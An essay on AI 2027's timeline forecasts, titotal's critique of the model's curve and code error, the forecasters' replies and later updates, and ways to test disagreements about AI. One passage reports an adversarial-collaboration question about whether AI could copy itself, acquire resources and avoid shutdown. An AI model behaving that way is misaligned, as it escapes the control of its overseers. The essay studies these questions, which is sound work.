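Two criticisms of a well-known forecast about AI give very different answers.

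### titotal's examination of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how companies might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates, which they considered equally likely to be too early or too late, were somewhat later. A supplement gave forecasts for when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

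Two months later a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He had read the code. One of the forecast's two methods extended METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, counted by the time a person would need. AI could then complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and the forecasters' best guess was that this length would next double in 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of doublings is then

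4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve, the length of tasks AI can do becomes unlimited in less than four years. titotal pointed out that the starting length doesn't affect that date. It would be the same if AI had started with tasks that take a nanosecond.

The forecasters answered at length about six months later, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They tie the speed of doubling to how capable AI already is, so anyone who assumes a lower starting point should also assume a slower first doubling. This answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on the 10%, which they had chosen with little explanation and no margin of error.

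titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had guessed that AI tools sped up the relevant research by only 3% to 30%. The cause was a programming mistake. The forecasters assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had meant to average only the gains over normal speed, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Fixing this moved the median date back by nine months.

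The forecasters also conceded that a graph they had circulated did not come from their model and that one of their arguments for accelerating growth was flawed. They liked titotal's demonstration that six different curves could arguably fit the data, with superhuman coders arriving within a year on one curve and never on another. titotal apologised for wrongly writing that the forecasters had left a parameter out of their write-up.

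The forecasters paid him and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting the faults they had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters also added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add such a warning because outsiders might then think the forecast useless, and he wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. The forecasters still denied that the model was bad, and said they should have given accelerating growth more weight.

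titotal does well on the seven questions, mainly because little of his case depends on anyone's motives. Any reader can add up the series or run the code. He concluded that the model did not deserve the trust people were placing in it, and he declined to offer a date of his own. His title is blunter than his article. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked him for the substance but objected to the word "bad" in the headline.

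### "Science fiction" and "hype"

Dismissing AI 2027 as science fiction or hype is much quicker than examining its reasoning. At first, titotal was happy to dismiss it and wait for its predictions to fail.

AI 2027 is written as a story, so "science fiction" is a fair description of its form. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Lifland accepted that vague statements are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but thought it valuable to work through a specific possibility, even an unlikely one. A critic who says that events will not unfold exactly like this therefore agrees with him on that point. This is not a reason to expect superhuman coders later than forecast, because an event can be likely even when every detailed story about it is unlikely.

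Calling a forecast "hype" is a charge about motive, so it needs evidence about the forecasters. If they had picked an early date to get attention, readers would have little reason to take their word. They did get attention, with almost a million visitors to their website in the first few weeks, but that does not show that they picked the date for that purpose.

Some of what the forecasters did next counts against the charge that they only wanted attention. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario against events and reported that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Attention-seekers would have been less likely to publish that result. A critic could answer that admitting errors is a good way to look honest. But if the critic dismisses early dates as hype and later dates as damage control, no date the forecasters could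 give would count against the charge.

The charge also applies to sceptics, who can attract readers by mocking a famous forecast. Readers who don't take the forecasters' word can still examine METR's measurements, the code and the dated predictions.

### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

The forecasters have since moved their dates both earlier and later. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the three forecasters' medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

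On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. "Superhuman" here means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

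Their main reason was METR's November study of Anthropic. From it, they calculated that AI was already progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been under 4% in even their most aggressive model.

titotal found real faults, and correcting them produced a later date. Within a year of their long reply, the forecasters had new evidence for an early date. He was still right about the code, but anyone who had taken his article as proof that superhuman coders were far away would have gone beyond both his conclusion and his evidence. The forecasters cannot claim that events vindicated their model either, because it had not led them to expect this pace.

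Other people who take the METR study seriously are less sure about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### When nobody has time to check

titotal's article was almost as long as the write-up he was criticising, and he covered only one of the forecast's supplements. Nobody can do that for every claim they meet. This is the hardest objection to insisting on object-level answers, because people who may never dismiss a claim by its source will spend their lives reading cranks.

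The objection is right that it makes sense not to investigate a claim when the source's word adds little to its probability and little would be lost by ignoring it even if it were true. But deciding not to investigate doesn't change how probable the claim is. A person who has not looked into a claim can say so and decline to act on it, but cannot tell others that it is false or that someone has refuted it.

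Whether a reason for not checking a claim is good enough also depends on the stakes. Suppose a householder has a neighbour whose warnings are right 2% of the time, and checking one takes half an hour, which she values at $20. If he says rain is getting into her shed, where it could do $100 of damage, ignoring him costs her $2 on average, so she should ignore him. If he says he smells gas, she has the same reason to doubt him, but a leak could do $200,000 of damage. Ignoring him would then cost her $4,000 on average, so she should check.

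High stakes cannot justify investigating every warning, or anyone could command attention by describing a large enough disaster. The householder can check for gas in half an hour and get an answer. If the neighbour had warned of an undetectable curse, the householder would have nothing to look for, and looking could not change what she did.

titotal's change of mind about AI 2027 fits this account. The forecast had not become more probable since he first dismissed it. But it kept spreading, helped by a video with millions of views, and he had seen people base life decisions on it, so any errors in it could do more harm.

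People who agree on a probability may still need to act differently. In AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, Lifland imagines someone who sees a 10% chance that AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) will arrive while they are at law school. They would regret enrolling if it did, but enrolling may still be reasonable because the degree will probably be worthwhile. A government that gave the same 10% to an event it was unprepared for would have good reason to start preparing. Lifland adds that refusing to guess doesn't avoid the question, since someone who enrols without considering AI is in effect assuming that AGI is far off.

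titotal advised people to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI. The forecasters agreed, but said that such plans must also work if AGI comes soon.

A reader can save work by checking one part of a report, which she picks at random, instead of investigating all of it. Suppose that careful authors make a serious mistake in 10% of the parts of a long report and careless ones in 60%, and that she initially thinks either kind is equally likely to have written this one. If she finds a serious mistake, the chance that the authors were careless rises to 86%. If she finds none, it falls to 31%. She can use this to judge how far to trust the rest of the report, but not to determine whether its conclusion is true.

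A reader can also use other people's work. Alignment Forum's *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism*, for example, lists posts that dispute the main arguments for AI risk on their merits. A reader who doubts those arguments can point to the post she finds most convincing, which gives the other side a specific objection to answer.

### Turning a dispute about reasoning into one about facts

Critics who suspect bias can sometimes replace the accusation with a question that has an answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, does this with the suspicion that AI companies' staff exaggerate how much AI helps them. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers even 7 times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question,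 and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. On the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The companies and the comparisons differ, but Anthropic could largely settle whether its staff are exaggerating by asking them the same question.

Tadepalli makes four arguments about the evidence before calling people's changes of mind "suspiciously asymmetric". A reader can assess those arguments without considering anyone's psychology.

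Tadepalli also names a crux, a claim that would change someone's mind about the larger question if it turned out differently. The forecasters think an AI able to take over AI research would soon lead to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Many people who expect superintelligence later think progress outside AI research will be slowed by other things, such as the need to collect data. METR's study was about AI research, so it gives neither side a reason to change its mind on this point. Evidence about how quickly AI improves at work where data is scarce would give them one.

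Registering predictions in advance makes it harder to reinterpret them later. AI 2027 predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a test of programming skill by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's yearly revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The errors went in both directions, as one would expect from honest forecasters, though the same people made and graded the predictions.

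They also had to choose how to combine the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. Anyone who registers predictions should therefore set the scoring rule at the same time.

Critics need to make a vague prediction more precise before they can test it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines "powerful AI" more exactly so that events could prove Anthropic's forecast wrong, then explains why it probably will be wrong. Bets can also commit people to a definition. Under a forum post announcing Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027*, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon, but acknowledged that this would not work for people who are certain that doom or utopia would soon follow, since they would have no use for their winnings.

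In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

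Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one point of the twenty-percentage-point gap between them. But when the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when harm might come and what form it might take, which neither side would have learned by calling the other hysterical or complacent.

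Later results showed that both camps had underestimated how fast AI would progress, but did not settle the dispute about danger. In 2025 the institute scored forecasts from a separate tournament it had run in 2022. The expert forecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Participants whose short-term forecasts were more accurate were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the others.

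### Habits of thought or specific claims

Someone who thinks an opponent reasons badly can either try to teach them to reason better or correct their mistakes one at a time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about this with a commenter who wanted Yudkowsky to write out the method behind his judgements on AI safety. The commenter said that otherwise Yudkowsky would have to keep correcting everyone's mistakes one by one, and nobody would learn the principle.

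Ngo preferred the corrections. He thought people learn to generalise from many specific cases, and that attempts to agree on high-level principles first have a very poor record. Philosophy of science, for example, has done little to improve science. Yudkowsky had also already written far more about how to think than about AI safety.

The commenter replied that this was the wrong comparison, because scientists who explain their own methods have often helped their fields, even if philosophers lecturing them from outside may achieve little. Once someone has stated a method, other people can find its flaws. Ngo accepted that AI safety is an awkward case, because researchers get few signals that they are on the right track. He thought Yudkowsky's intuitions about failed proposals, if correct, would be useful examples to learn from.

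The dispute over AI 2027 gives Ngo some support. The forecasters and titotal still disagree about whether anyone should base decisions on a model that has been tested so little. Their argument about how to average two numbers ended with a corrected program, which moved the predicted date nine months later. The forecasters also said afterwards that they should pay more attention to how well their models fit the past.
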